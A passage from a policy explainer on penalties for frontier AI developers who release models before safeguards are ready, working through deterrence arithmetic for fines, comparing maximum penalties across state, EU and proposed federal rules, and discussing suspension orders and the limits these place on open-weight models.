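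The clause would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. To prevent such incidents, a legislature would need to impose a separate duty on companies for models they use or test internally.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose that releasing a model before its safeguards are ready is worth $100 million to a developer, and that the authorities have a one-in-two chance of punishing the developer. To deter the release, the fine must be at least $100 million divided by one half, or $200 million. If the chance falls to one in ten, the fine must be at least $1 billion. The clause's limit of four times the gain is therefore enough only if the chance of punishment is at least one in four.

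| Rule | Maximum penalty | What it would take to reach $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 200 violations |
| New York and Illinois laws | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 68 violations |
| EU AI Act, for frontier models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover of about $6.7 billion |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $1 million per day | 200 days |
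| FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 20 days |

The figures for the two federal proposals come from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The penalties apply to different breaches, and none of the three state laws directly bans an unsafe release. To reach the necessary sum, a California court would have to count one early release as 200 separate violations, which is hard to imagine. Only the EU's penalty grows with the company's size. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, though regulators may well impose much less.

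### Stopping a release

Regulators can also deter a breach by taking away the profit. Suppose the developer releases its model 50 days early and earns an extra $2 million a day, or $100 million in all. If the authorities detect the breach, they order the model off the market after ten days, until its safeguards are ready on day 50.

1. A developer that escapes detection gains $100 million. One that the authorities catch gains only $20 million.
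2. With even odds, the expected gain is $60 million instead of $100 million.
3. The fine has to be at least $60 million divided by one half, or $120 million instead of $200 million.

If the order also kept the model off the market for another 60 days, the developer would lose $120 million in sales that it could have made lawfully. Being caught would then cost it $100 million overall, which equals the $100 million it gains if it isn't caught. The law could deter the breach without a fine. A suspension that long would also harm customers who rely on the model, so courts might reserve it for deliberate breaches.

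On 12 June 2026, as CSIS notes, the federal government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The FRONTIER Act would create a more specific power, allowing officials to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Deliberately defying an order would be a crime, which matters because executives could not pass a prison sentence on to their company as they could a fine. The bill would also limit federal power by making this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

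Suspending a model works only while the developer controls access to it. Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, an order to withdraw the model cannot recover the copies. The agency's last chance to stop a dangerous open model is therefore the 14-day notice period before release.
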